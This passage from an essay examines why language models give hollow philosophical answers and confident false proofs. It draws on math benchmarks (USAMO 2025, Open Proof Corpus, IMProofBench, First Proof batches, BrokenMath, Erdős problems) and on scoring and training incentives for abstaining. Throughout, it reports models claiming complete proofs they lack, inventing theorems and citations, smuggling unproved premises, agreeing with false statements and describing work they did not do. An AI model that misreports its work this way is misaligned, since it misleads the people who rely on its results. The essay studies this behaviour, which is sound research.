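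For overconfidence, the essay's main evidence is a comparison of two older OpenAI models. On factual questions about people, o3 made up answers 33% of the time and its predecessor o1 16% of the time. This is suggestive at best, because the models may have differed in more than their amount of RLVR. It also concerns questions with known answers, whereas in philosophy the more relevant fault would be treating an unsettled question as settled, for example by simply naming a theory when asked which moral theory is correct. According to the essay, there is no known measurement of whether models do this more often as RLVR continues.

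The central claim is also untested. The author knew of no evaluation comparing the philosophical work of checkpoints with different amounts of each kind of training. The results would be hard to interpret, because developers mix the stages and may train even an early checkpoint on reasoning written by older RLVR models. RLVR probably helps with parts of philosophy too, such as keeping a long argument consistent and checking its steps. More capable models were better graders in Cooper and colleagues' study, which is hard to reconcile with RLVR doing severe damage, although those models may have improved for reasons unrelated to RLVR.

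The essay suggests starting with open models that come in pretrained, instruction-trained and reasoning versions. Philosophers could grade the best of many answers from each version on whether they identify a trap in the question, consider alternatives and keep track of uncertainty. If the earlier versions did no better than the later ones, that would count against the checkpoint hypothesis, but it wouldn't refute the training-signal view, because training can fail to teach a skill without destroying it.

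### Carlsmith on ability and disposition

Joe Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* distinguishes the ability to do good philosophy from the disposition to do it. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. He uses "human-like philosophy" to mean philosophy that people would endorse on reflection, including when they apply a familiar concept such as manipulation or honesty to an unfamiliar case.

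Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AI to be able to do philosophy well by default, because a system that is better than humans across the board is also better at philosophy. That is nearly true by definition, and it doesn't settle when the ability will arrive, which he agrees could matter a great deal. He thinks the larger problem will be getting a capable system to use the ability. A model might be able to handle a question as a careful philosopher would and still produce something else, because training rewarded that instead.

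This might be harder in philosophy than in other fields where experiments are difficult. People can't yet check a forecast about the distant future, but they can test the same forecasting method on next month's events. They can try out a safety argument on a system where mistakes would do little harm. Philosophy, and ethics especially, never provides this kind of feedback. We can find out whether people agree on a moral question, but we can't find out in the same way whether they are right.

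Carlsmith also thinks that some philosophical questions, particularly in ethics, may have no objectively correct answer. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, doesn't discuss philosophy but offers a way to quantify the effect of such indeterminacy. He defines a task's "reliability ceiling" as the share of the uncertainty about the desired output that the prompt resolves. If there are four equally likely outputs and the prompt narrows them to two, it resolves one of two bits of uncertainty and the ceiling is 0.5. Training can't raise it. But the ceiling limits how well a model can match one particular desired output. Someone can give a good argument for either side of an unsettled question, so the ceiling doesn't explain why a model would give a hollow one.

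Carlsmith's proposals include training on excellent examples of philosophical reasoning, using the best human judges, and developing ways to evaluate work that people couldn't have produced themselves. In the discussion under *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Dai replied that human feedback is slow and expensive, that it may fail when a very capable system optimizes against it, and that philosophy has no trustworthy standard to use instead. He added that philosophers disagree so much that many of their methods and conclusions must be wrong, which makes even expert examples doubtful training material. He also warned that an AI might look competent at philosophy without having learned all the important parts.

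If Carlsmith's distinction already applies to today's models, some hollow output should be fairly easy to fix. A model that gives the "smuggling" reply to the Aunt Dahlia puzzle might find the real problem when asked to name the faulty premise and say exactly what that premise has to mean. If it still doesn't, either it lacks the ability or the request wasn't enough to bring it out.

### Humans had no answer key either

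An obvious objection is that people learned to do philosophy without checkable rewards. Bentham's Bulldog points out that evolution selected humans for reproduction, which solving philosophical puzzles didn't help with. Philosophical ability came along with general intelligence. He thinks people now know some philosophical truths that aren't obvious, such as that the best population is not simply the one with the highest average happiness. If general intelligence was enough for humans, it might be enough for AI.

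This is a good objection to the claim that nobody can learn philosophy without an answer key, but a weaker one to the claim that missing checks explain what current models do. Humans and language models learn very differently, so a method that worked for one may not work for the other. The human record is also mixed, as the surveys of philosophers show. Bentham's Bulldog himself says it isn't obvious that superintelligence would bring exceptional philosophical ability. Better reasoning might only make a system's beliefs more consistent, and consistent beliefs can still rest on bad starting points.

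Bentham's Bulldog also discusses a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman to use checkable questions to choose an AI for philosophy. Developers would build several AIs that reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. They would test them on questions with known answers in mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask the one that did best about philosophy. The plan depends on good reasoning being much the same in both kinds of subject, and Bentham's Bulldog accepts that it may not be.

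He also proposes that philosophers grade AI systems, which would then grade more capable successors. This assumes that people can recognise better philosophy than they can write, much as someone can appreciate a great philosopher without being one. A reader commenting at Forethought, which published the essay, said this was far from obvious. If experts can recognise philosophy better than their own, preference training on their judgments could supply much of the missing signal, and hollow output would be partly a result of how developers choose and pay their judges.

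### What the training-signal view predicts

The view predicts that models will give hollow answers to easy philosophical questions more often than to equally difficult mathematical ones. Models may still answer some of the philosophical questions well, because some of what they learn from pretraining and mathematics may carry over, and a very easy question may need nothing more. But making the questions easier shouldn't by itself close the gap, because easy philosophical questions usually lack a check too. The gap should be smaller in areas such as elementary logic, where developers can grade the answers automatically.

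If missing checks are to blame, a model trained with RLVR should do increasingly sound work on hard mathematics problems that it sometimes solves, because it can learn only from those. On problems it never solves, RLVR doesn't directly reward sound partial work or admitting failure, so hollow proofs would not be surprising. Finding them there would fit both this explanation and the one based on difficulty.

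The kind of check used in training should make more of a difference. Imagine two models, one trained only on final answers and the other on complete proofs that a checker examined step by step. The second should write fewer hollow proofs. A defender of the difficulty view could reply that the second model had become better at mathematics, so researchers would need to compare the models only on problems that both fail. If difficulty causes hollowness, their failed proofs should be about equally hollow, whereas if missing checks cause it, the model trained on whole proofs should more often produce steps that a mathematician could use.

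## Confident false proofs on hard and open mathematics

Testing what the difficulty view predicts about mathematics requires giving models problems they can't solve and reading their answers. Mathematicians have done this several times since early 2025, but they mostly recorded whether each proof was correct and whether the model admitted failure, so their results provide more evidence about bluffing than about hollowness.

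### Competition problems in 2025

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, tested reasoning models on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the country's strongest high-school students. They ran the first models within hours of the problems' release, before the solutions could have entered any training data. Eleven models eventually attempted each problem four times, producing 264 solutions. The four graders had been on a national olympiad team or reached the final stage of selection for one. Two of them marked each solution out of seven, giving partial credit for meaningful progress.

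Leading models already matched top human contestants in competitions that require only a numerical answer. On these proofs, the best model, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%. Seven of the eleven models scored below 5%. The top four earned most of their points on the two easiest problems. Human contestants often fail too, but they usually know when they have. The models almost always claimed success. The only exceptions were two attempts at the second problem, in which OpenAI's o3 said it couldn't produce a rigorous solution.

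The instructions may have encouraged the bluffing. They asked for a thorough answer, told the model that human judges would grade it and warned against skipping steps, but didn't mention that it could submit a partial solution or say that it was stuck.

The graders noted the first mistake in each failed solution, and the most common kind was flawed logic. Claude 3.7, for example, proved a claim for one case and then treated it as proved for every case. OpenAI's o3-mini often called an essential step "trivial" and left it out. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had trouble with a problem, it tended to cite plausible theorems that apparently don't exist. All four of its solutions to the sixth problem cited works that the graders couldn't find.

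Some mistakes looked like habits from training on final answers. Many models put an answer in a box, the format that automatic graders read, even when the problem asked only for a proof. The model QwQ correctly found that all even numbers met the conditions of the fifth problem, then boxed the single number 2. Models also found patterns in small cases and asserted that the patterns always held, which is a good strategy when only the final number counts.

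These scores soon went out of date. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that in July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model and Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But the old proofs are still useful here, because the prediction is about what a model writes when it cannot solve a problem.

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), a much larger collection, confirmed that models rarely admit failure. It contains 5,062 proofs by six models, covering 1,010 competition problems, mostly at high-school level. Thirteen judges marked the proofs as correct or incorrect, and 43% were correct. Two judges marking the same proof agreed about 90% of the time. Only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, or fewer than 7%, included a statement that the model couldn't solve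 the problem, and all but five of those 114 came from o3.

o3 wrote about 18% of the proofs in the corpus but made 96% of the admissions of failure. Difficulty alone can't easily explain this gap, because other models attempted many of the same problems. How often a model admits failure must therefore depend on the model itself, presumably including how its developer trained it. Even o3 gave a wrong proof more often than it admitted being stuck.

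The corpus also shows that a correct final answer is weak evidence of a valid proof. On one set of problems, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the right answer about equally often. When the judges also required a valid proof, Gemini's accuracy fell by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. Training that checks only final answers would have given those faulty proofs full reward.

Models may also fail to detect their own mistakes. Dekoninck and colleagues had four models judge proofs written by all four, and three were least accurate when judging their own. Many false proofs, although still bluffs, may therefore come from errors that the model didn't detect rather than failures that it was hiding.

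### Research problems

*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) collects harder questions from working mathematicians. The 2026 version has 77 problems from 44 contributors, who describe 23 of the problems as open research questions. Models can search the web and run mathematical software. The author of each problem grades the solutions from 0 (no progress) to 3 (complete) without knowing which model wrote them. GPT-5.4 solved 49% of the problems completely, Gemini 3.1 Pro 46% and Claude Opus 4.6 32%.

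The models hardly ever abstained, even on the 23 open questions. GPT-5 solved one of these in December 2025, and no model had solved any of the others. Users strongly preferred an admission of failure to a convincing mistake.

A typical failed solution contained one false claim or unjustified assumption that made the problem much easier. The model often called it a "well-known result". Different models sometimes took the same shortcut independently, so comparing their answers could make a mistake look like a consensus. Schmitt and colleagues found no evidence that models knowingly presented flawed arguments, though the researchers often couldn't see the models' reasoning.

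Much of this work was wrong but not hollow. GPT-5.4 completely solved 49% of the problems and made no progress on only 9%, so it must have earned partial credit on the other 42%, or about four-fifths of the problems it failed to finish. The graders thought about 60% of its attempts contained something that could help an expert, although they agreed less about usefulness than about the overall score. But about 10% of solutions across all the models showed a fundamental misunderstanding of a mathematical concept.

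In February 2026 eleven mathematicians released the first of several batches of problems under the name First Proof. The ten problems were lemmas, small results needed to prove a larger theorem, from the mathematicians' own research. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, the models the organisers tested produced confident proofs for all ten, but only two were correct. A nearly identical proof of one of those two already existed. For another problem, an archived web page contained a sketch of the proof, but the models couldn't fill in the gaps.

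OpenAI spent a week on the same problems with its newest internal models and feedback from mathematicians. It thought six of its ten solutions were probably correct, but critics soon pointed to possible holes in at least one of those six. Scientific American described most of the submissions as "very convincing nonsense", though experts had not had time to check them all.

The mathematicians who set the problems also explained where the models' proofs failed. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) uses these explanations to identify four recurring faults. One was inventing lemmas or even whole papers. Another was solving an easier problem without saying so. For example, one question asked for a random process with a particular long-run distribution and ruled out using that distribution to define the process, but a model used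 it anyway. A third was failing to make the parts of a proof fit together. In a geometry problem, a model correctly smoothed a surface near each corner but never checked that the smoothed pieces were compatible.

They call the remaining fault "premise smuggling", which means asserting a crucial claim as if it were background knowledge. In one problem, Martin Hairer asked whether two probability distributions over random fields are equivalent, meaning that they agree on which events have probability zero. They aren't, but a model answered that they are because it assumed a closely related equivalence that fails in three dimensions, where the problem is set. It called this assumption "a fundamental result in constructive field theory" and reasoned correctly from there.

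Banerjee and Bhattacharjee then examined eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, wrote for three of the problems. All eight were incorrect and depended on a smuggled premise, and none contained a citation that the researchers could confirm was fake. Eight proofs from one model can't show how common smuggled premises are, especially as the same researchers defined the category and applied it. But checking citations would not catch one, because a smuggled premise has no citation.

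### Proofs of false statements

The studies discussed so far examined what models write when they fail. They can't show whether the same models would bluff less on problems within their ability, because a correct proof of a true theorem isn't a bluff. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) avoids this limitation by asking models to prove false versions of problems. A false statement has no proof, so a model that claims to prove one is bluffing, however easy the original problem was.

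The researchers took problems from 2025 competitions and had GPT-5-mini turn them into plausible false statements. One original problem asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root, and the altered version asks for a proof that it has none. An olympiad medallist checked and improved the results, which left 504 false statements. Ten models tried to prove them. GPT-5-mini then judged each response three times, and the majority verdict decided whether the model had fallen for the false statement. These verdicts matched human ones on 95% of a sample of 250 responses.

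GPT-5 did best, but it still "proved" 29% of the false statements. DeepSeek-V3.1 did worst, at 70%.

For the problems that ask for a proof, the researchers also checked whether each model could solve the original problem. GPT-5 went along with 21.5% of the false statements when it had solved the original and 47.7% when it hadn't. For Qwen3-235B, an open model, the figures were 55.6% and 83.5%. Most of the other models showed a clear difference in the same direction. The exceptions were Grok 4 (41.0% and 45.6%) and GPT-OSS-120B (42.4% and 43.2%).

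Most models bluff more when they can't solve the original problem, as the difficulty view predicts. Some of that difference is expected, because a model that can prove the polynomial has a nonreal root has good reason to reject the claim that it has none. But GPT-5 also bluffed on about a fifth of the problems it could solve, and for two models the difference was small. The division into solved and unsolved problems is approximate, because a small model graded the original solutions.

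Petrov and colleagues' proof problems were harder than their final-answer problems, so they also compared groups chosen to be equally difficult. For each model, they selected proof problems on which its success rate was within two percentage points of its rate on the final-answer problems. On average, models solved about 80% of the original problems in both groups. Most models still accepted more falsehoods among the proof problems, and for Qwen3-235B the difference was 22.5 percentage points.

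A program can check a final answer much more easily than a proof, so the training-signal view would lead us to expect this result. But Grok 4 and both DeepSeek models accepted more falsehoods among the final-answer problems, with a gap of 18.3 points for DeepSeek-V3.1. The comparison also used only about 95 proof problems per model, and it matched them by how often the model itself succeeded, not by how hard people find them.

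The researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, or uncritical agreement with the user, and a request for a proof does imply that one exists. But sycophancy can't easily explain why models were, if anything, more likely to go along with a false theorem when the conversation made it look as if they had proposed it themselves. The increases reached 15.6 points.

Telling the models to check the problem first reduced the rate, by 34.1 points for DeepSeek-V3.1. That model could evidently detect many of the errors but often didn't check for them unless told to. Even when told to check, it often proved the correct version without telling the user that the original was wrong.

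*Euston*, which covers a newer set of altered statements from research papers, attributes this kind of behaviour to training that rewards models for answering but not for abstaining. If that is right, difficulty determines when a model can't answer without bluffing, and training explains why it bluffs instead of abstaining.

### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

An episode from October 2025 is easy to mistake for a bluff. The twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the episode began with a modest post about GPT-5 and problem 339, which the model had identified as solved 20 years earlier. Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then posted about ten problems "listed as open" and significant partial progress on eleven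 others.

Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". He also claimed progress on another eleven and said that all of them had been open for decades.

Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers that solved the problems, and he personally hadn't known about them. On his website, "open" only means that he doesn't know of a paper with a solution. Weil's post later disappeared, and OpenAI employees who had spread the claim apologised, as Nusca (2025) reports in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*

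Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney described the work a month later, in a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025). For every problem listed as open, they had asked GPT-5 to search the internet for a solution or, failing that, significant partial progress. GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems and notable partial results on ten others. It also contributed an idea to a new solution to problem 848 that built on suggestions from people on Bloom's website.

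Some of the papers were very hard to find. One solution appeared in a brief remark between two theorems, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German. Another paper proved something more general than the problem required and mentioned neither Erdős nor his question. In a third case, GPT-5 found a result about a slightly different question and supplied the short argument that connected the two.

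GPT-5's task was to find papers, and it found real ones that contained the solutions. Sellke and Sawhney saw no case in which it pretended to have found a correct reference, although it sometimes overstated partial progress. They used GPT-5 to filter some of the responses automatically, so they may not have seen every bad answer. The famous false claim came from Weil, not GPT-5. The Decoder noted that "found solutions" is ambiguous, since it can mean working them out or looking them up. The episode is much better evidence that people exaggerate what AI has done than that models bluff.

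The same collection describes a real bluff by GPT-5. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked it a question about sets of lines between n points. A rule picks out certain lines and forbids any set that contains an odd number of those lines. They asked how many rules it takes to forbid every clique, meaning every set made up of all the lines among two or more of the points. With three points, one rule that picks out all three lines is enough, because any two points have one line between them and the full triangle has three, and both numbers are odd.

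GPT-5 quickly found an argument that roughly n rules are always enough. It then insisted that this number couldn't be reduced by more than a small constant, backing this with a series of faulty arguments. At one point it falsely claimed that one of the two researchers had asked the question on an online forum and that someone had answered "n". But one of the faulty arguments contained the main idea of a correct proof. When the researchers challenged GPT-5, it produced an elegant proof that at least n/2 rules (rounded down) are necessary, which turned out to be the exact answer. It didn't mention that the mathematician Noga Alon had posted the same proof nearly three years earlier.

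### Google DeepMind's attempt at 700 open problems

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by Google DeepMind to solve open Erdős problems. In one week in December 2025, the team ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. One component of the agent checked its solutions, and mathematicians graded the ones that passed.

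| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Solutions that passed the agent's own check | 212 |
| Solutions that graders could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and relevant to the intended problem | 13 |
| Apparently new | 5 |

The 137 flawed solutions are the strongest evidence here of confident failure on open problems. They make up more than two-thirds of the solutions that graders could mark, and all of them had passed the agent's own check. But the check also held back answers to 488 problems, so the system as a whole abstained on about 70% of all the problems. The underlying model might have claimed to solve more of them without the check.

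Another 50 solutions were valid but answered a question that Erdős hadn't intended, often a trivial one. The model's mistakes only partly explain this. Some problem statements contained errors from the website or from Erdős's own papers, and Aletheia wasn't given the website's mathematical conventions.

Eight of the 13 relevant solutions already existed in the literature. Aletheia had found five of them there and had apparently worked out the other three independently. Of the five new results, two solved a whole problem and three solved part of one. The team judged that none would justify a research paper on its own and that some were no harder than exercises for graduate students.

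Feng and colleagues concluded that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* similarly reports that mathematicians generally regard AI's early Erdős solutions as low-hanging fruit. One of the problems, number 397, had appeared in a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team. Whether a problem is open is therefore a poor measure of its difficulty, although models have since solved open problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. The figure of 13 out of 700 also doesn't measure how often Aletheia could prove a theorem, because it had looked up five of the 13 solutions in published work and nobody graded the 488 answers it held back.

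### Is a false proof hollow?

A false proof is hollow only if nothing in it is worth keeping. The 2025 olympiad results are the closest thing to large-scale evidence of such proofs. Graders gave partial credit for meaningful progress, but on four of the six problems no model averaged more than 0.6 points out of seven. Most of those solutions claimed to be complete but contained almost nothing that earned a point. By contrast, GPT-5.4 usually earned partial credit when it failed to finish an IMProofBench problem.

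A model may make partial progress on a problem slightly beyond its ability but produce only the appearance of a proof when the problem is much too hard. That would be a more precise version of the difficulty view. But the two studies used different marking schemes. The olympiad graders mainly awarded points for steps towards a known solution, so a sound lemma that didn't help reach one could earn nothing.

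A false proof may be hollow in the same way as empty philosophy, even if a reader can point to the mistake. Hairer could identify the exact claim that ruined the proof about random fields, but a reader can sometimes do the same in philosophy, as with Opus 4's "smuggling" answer to the Aunt Dahlia puzzle.

A proof of this kind is hollow in much the same sense as the philosophical answer, because both confidently assert a step that needed an argument. Opus 4 asserted that the premise about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs made a moral claim, and the proof about random fields asserted the equivalence that was in doubt. The proof's later steps were valid, but they depended on that false equivalence, so they established nothing.

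One of GPT-5's arguments about cliques, by contrast, contained an idea that led to a correct proof, so an objection gave the model something to repair. When the philosophers interviewed in 2024 challenged models, they got only corrections that looked convincing. But those models were much older than GPT-5, so the difference may have nothing to do with the subject. Challenging a single step is still a useful way to test whether a failed argument has any content.

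Pointing out a mistake has different consequences in mathematics and philosophy. Mathematicians agree that one false step invalidates a proof, so its author has to repair or withdraw it. A philosopher can often reply that the critic has misread a term, or reject one of the critic's premises, as Chalmers observed of philosophical arguments in general. An empty philosophical argument can therefore remain in dispute after criticism that would refute an equally empty proof. Some philosophy may also be too vague to contain a definite mistake.

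Finding the mistake in a proof can still take a lot of expert time. Feng and colleagues relied on their agent's own check because they didn't have enough experts to read 700 solutions. A false proof may be as persuasive as an empty essay until an expert reads it closely.

Gowers, who also contributed to the 2025 collection, gives the account that most resembles the complaint about philosophy. GPT-5 could solve well-defined subproblems for him in seconds. But when he asked models more open-ended questions or suggested a rough idea for a proof, he would get a reply that the idea worked, with details that didn't survive close scrutiny. This happened even with GPT-5 Pro, the strongest version he had tried. In his experience, the same model could be sound on one kind of mathematical question and hollow on another. Both explanations can account for that, because open-ended questions tend to be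 harder and are also less like the checkable problems used in training.

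## Whether bluffing changes when scoring or training changes

Difficulty can explain why a model fails to solve a problem, but the model could still admit the failure, just as a student can write "I got stuck here" on an exam. Whether it does may depend on how people score its answers and what its developers rewarded in training. Nearly all the admissions of failure in the Open Proof Corpus came from o3, which suggests that models differ in this even on similar problems.

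### When guessing pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and abstaining earns 0. A model whose chance of being right is p can expect p − (1 − p)c points if it answers. That is more than zero when

p > c / (1 + c)

With no penalty for a wrong answer, the threshold is zero, so a model with one chance in a thousand of being right should still answer. With a penalty of 1, it should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong, and with a penalty of 3, only if it is at least 75% sure. Until 2016, the SAT, the American college admission test, took off a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. That puts the threshold at one fifth, the same as the chance of guessing correctly at random, so students gained nothing on average from blind guesses.

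*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper by Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, uses this reasoning to explain why models make things up. Some errors are a statistical consequence of pretraining, because the training text doesn't let a model tell every true statement from every plausible false one. Errors persist because most of the tests that developers care about give zero points for both a blank and a wrong answer, which rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for mistakes in the question itself. For example, a question might include an instruction to answer only if the model is more than 90% confident, because a wrong answer loses 9 points.

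If wrong answers never score lower than blanks in training, then training on many questions will reinforce the habit of answering, even if the model never does this arithmetic.

The calculation assumes that the grader catches every wrong answer. If the grader instead catches only a share d of them and gives the rest full marks, the threshold falls to 1 − 1/(d(1 + c)). With a penalty of c = 1 and a grader who misses a quarter of all false proofs, a model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above one third. If the grader misses half of them, the threshold is zero and bluffing is always the better strategy, as it is with no penalty.

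False proofs can be hard to catch. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt complains that models cite a published result as if it were stronger than it is, or bury a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. "The models are not very honest," he says. The problem is presumably worse in philosophy, since a penalty for hollow arguments has no effect when the judge mistakes them for good ones.

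### The second First Proof batch

First Proof's first batch of problems had no official grading. For the second, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, ran all the systems themselves and recruited 30 experts to referee the solutions. The ten problems came from the contributors' own research, and each had an unpublished human proof of at most eight pages. The contributors tried the problems on several leading models before choosing them, and no model solved any of the ten. Each system then had up to 24 hours to work without human help. Two or three referees read each solution without knowing which system had written it, and the editors rated it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions or rejected. The first two ratings counted as a pass.

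Three of the four systems relied mainly on OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. One was the model on its own. The others were "harnesses", software that calls a model many times and has it check and revise its work. ProofCouncil, from a team based mainly in Zurich and Aarhus, declined to answer six problems and submitted nothing on a seventh because of a technical fault. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and a harness from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), each declined five. Princeton's Momus, which used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, declined one.

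That makes 17 passes and 22 failures. The editors' summaries describe only four of the 22 failed solutions as openly incomplete. Two more were inconsistent about whether they were complete, including one that opened with a statement that it was partial but then mostly read like a complete solution. Four of these six solutions came from Momus.

Even those four may not reflect the model's candour. The Momus team reported that timeouts had corrupted parts of the run and that, as one symptom, the surrounding software had inserted disclaimers.

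The more telling comparison is between systems built on the same model. No system solved the fourth problem, which concerns how much a map between four-dimensional boxes must stretch areas. ProofCouncil made some progress beyond the existing literature and said clearly that it had not proved the main result. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own deduced the answer from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth, but the paper contains no such theorem. On the fifth problem, the UCLA harness acknowledged a gap, while ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed a complete proof and hid the central difficulty behind an incorrect citation.

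In each pair, both attempts used the same main model on the same problem and failed, but only one included an admission of failure, so difficulty alone can't explain the difference. The harnesses also cost far more to run, about $950 against $10 on the fourth problem, and the extra checking may have exposed gaps that went undetected when the model ran alone. The instructions differed too. OpenAI's prompt told ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to "not return until a complete proof is achieved", which leaves little room to abstain. The editors' summaries don't describe any of the model's five failed solutions as openly partial.

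The ratings did not reward candor, so this is a case where c is zero. The editors rejected both ProofCouncil's honest partial result on the fourth problem and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's invented theorem.

Many of the failed solutions also looked hollow. Referees repeatedly found that solutions explained routine steps in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments". ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to the eighth problem was mostly clear, but the crucial step consisted of one vague paragraph and several irrelevant citations.

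Pressure to finish can also be useful. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports that a basic language model faced with an unsolved problem will either say it is too hard or invent a solution, and that developers use other models to push it to keep trying. *New Math from OpenAI*, by the blogger Zvi, reports that when OpenAI tried an internal model on about 4,000 problems in autumn 2026, the prompt told it that even if a problem was open "you should resolve it and present a full solution". A model that declined every open problem would have missed the major results that followed. An instruction like this makes sense if somebody checks the proofs afterwards, but is riskier if the reader has to trust them.

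### Negative marking in the third batch

In October 2026 First Proof (2026) introduced negative scores to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and a submission counted as correct if it averaged at least 0.5. A system scored zero on a problem if it submitted nothing. The test gave five systems ten new problems, with human proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the models each system used. The numbers of correct answers come from *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

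The last column below uses a simplified rule, in which a correct submission earns 1, any other submission loses 1 and a blank earns 0. It assumes that every system except Siege submitted all ten answers. The referees used a finer scale.

| System | Main model | Correct | Declined | Total under the simplified rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro, with others | 9 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 0 | 4 |
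| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

Siege, a harness provided by Anthropic, declined half the problems. It had fewer correct answers than MerLean but scores higher under the simplified rule, as it would with any penalty above a quarter of a point. Three of its five submissions were correct, which fits a system that answers when it is more likely right than wrong, though five submissions are far too few to establish that.

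It is also unclear whether Siege was right to leave five problems blank. ProofCouncil missed only one problem in the whole batch, so it solved at least four of those five. We don't know whether Siege had a good proof of any of them, because the referees graded only what it submitted.

GPT-6 Astra's failure to abstain doesn't necessarily mean that it ignored the penalty. A system that is right 70% of the time, and can't tell which of its proofs are wrong, should submit all of them when a mistake loses 1 point. Humanize, by contrast, would have scored better by submitting nothing, because every one of its submissions contained major errors.

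All five systems faced the same scoring rule, so the penalty can't explain why only Siege declined problems. The systems used different models and software, and Siege's designers may have built it to withhold doubtful proofs regardless of the scoring. The referees assigned their scores after the runs had ended, so the penalty could not have trained any of the systems. It could have affected the answers only if the developers took it into account when they built the systems or wrote the instructions.

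Comparing June with October doesn't help either, because the models, the problems and some of the teams had changed as well. A proper test would give one model the same problems several times, state a different penalty each time, and have experts grade the proofs it withheld along with those it submitted. If difficulty alone caused bluffing, the share of failed attempts that the model presented as complete would stay the same whatever the penalty.

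In a Carnegie Mellon study reported by Inc. Russia, nine systems each wrote papers on the same 15 open scientific problems, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed a scientific integrity check, most often because they described work the system hadn't done. GPT-6 Astra produced 11 papers without violations, GPT-5.6 Sol six, Claude Opus 5.5 four, and the other six systems none.

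Honesty did not follow ability exactly, though the better systems may have had fewer failures to hide. Opus 5.5 ranked above GPT-5.6 Sol on how many papers the judge rated as meeting at least 90% of the requirements, but it had fewer clean papers. GPT-6 Astra was itself the judge, which is a reason for caution about its first place. Human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time.

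### Training a model to admit failure

Negative marking could have more effect during training. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem when all eight attempts fail and each earns 0. If wrong answers instead earn −1 and abstentions 0, and seven attempts are wrong while one is an abstention, the mean is −0.875 and the standard deviation about 0.33. The abstention then gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as a single correct attempt among eight under ordinary scoring. A model could therefore learn to admit failure from problems far beyond its ability, as long as it sometimes does so already.

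Penalizing wrong answers may teach the model to give up too early. If it solves a problem one time in ten, a penalty of 1 makes abstaining the better policy, and the model will stop making the attempts it could have learned from.

*DeepSeekMath-V2*, a November 2025 paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a way to avoid this problem. The model writes a proof, then assesses it and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. A second model, trained on experts' grades, scores the proof independently. This second score makes up 76% of the reward, and the accuracy of the self-assessment makes up 24%. A further check tests whether the faults listed in the assessment are real.

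If a proof is worthless, the model can earn up to 0.24 by saying so and nothing by calling it complete. Suppose a proof is right with probability p and otherwise wrong. Calling it complete earns 0.76p + 0.24p on average, while admitting that it fails earns 0.76p + 0.24(1 − p). Calling it complete is better only when p is above one half, the same threshold as with a penalty of 1. But here an admission doesn't reduce what the proof itself earns, so the model has no incentive to stop trying.

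DeepSeek reports that the trained system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and that on problems it couldn't fully solve, it usually identified real faults in its own proofs. This suggests that training can make a model more honest about hard problems without making the problems easier. But the evidence comes from the developer, and the reward depends on how well a model grades the proofs. If the grader accepts a bluff, the system gets full marks for both the proof and the self-assessment.

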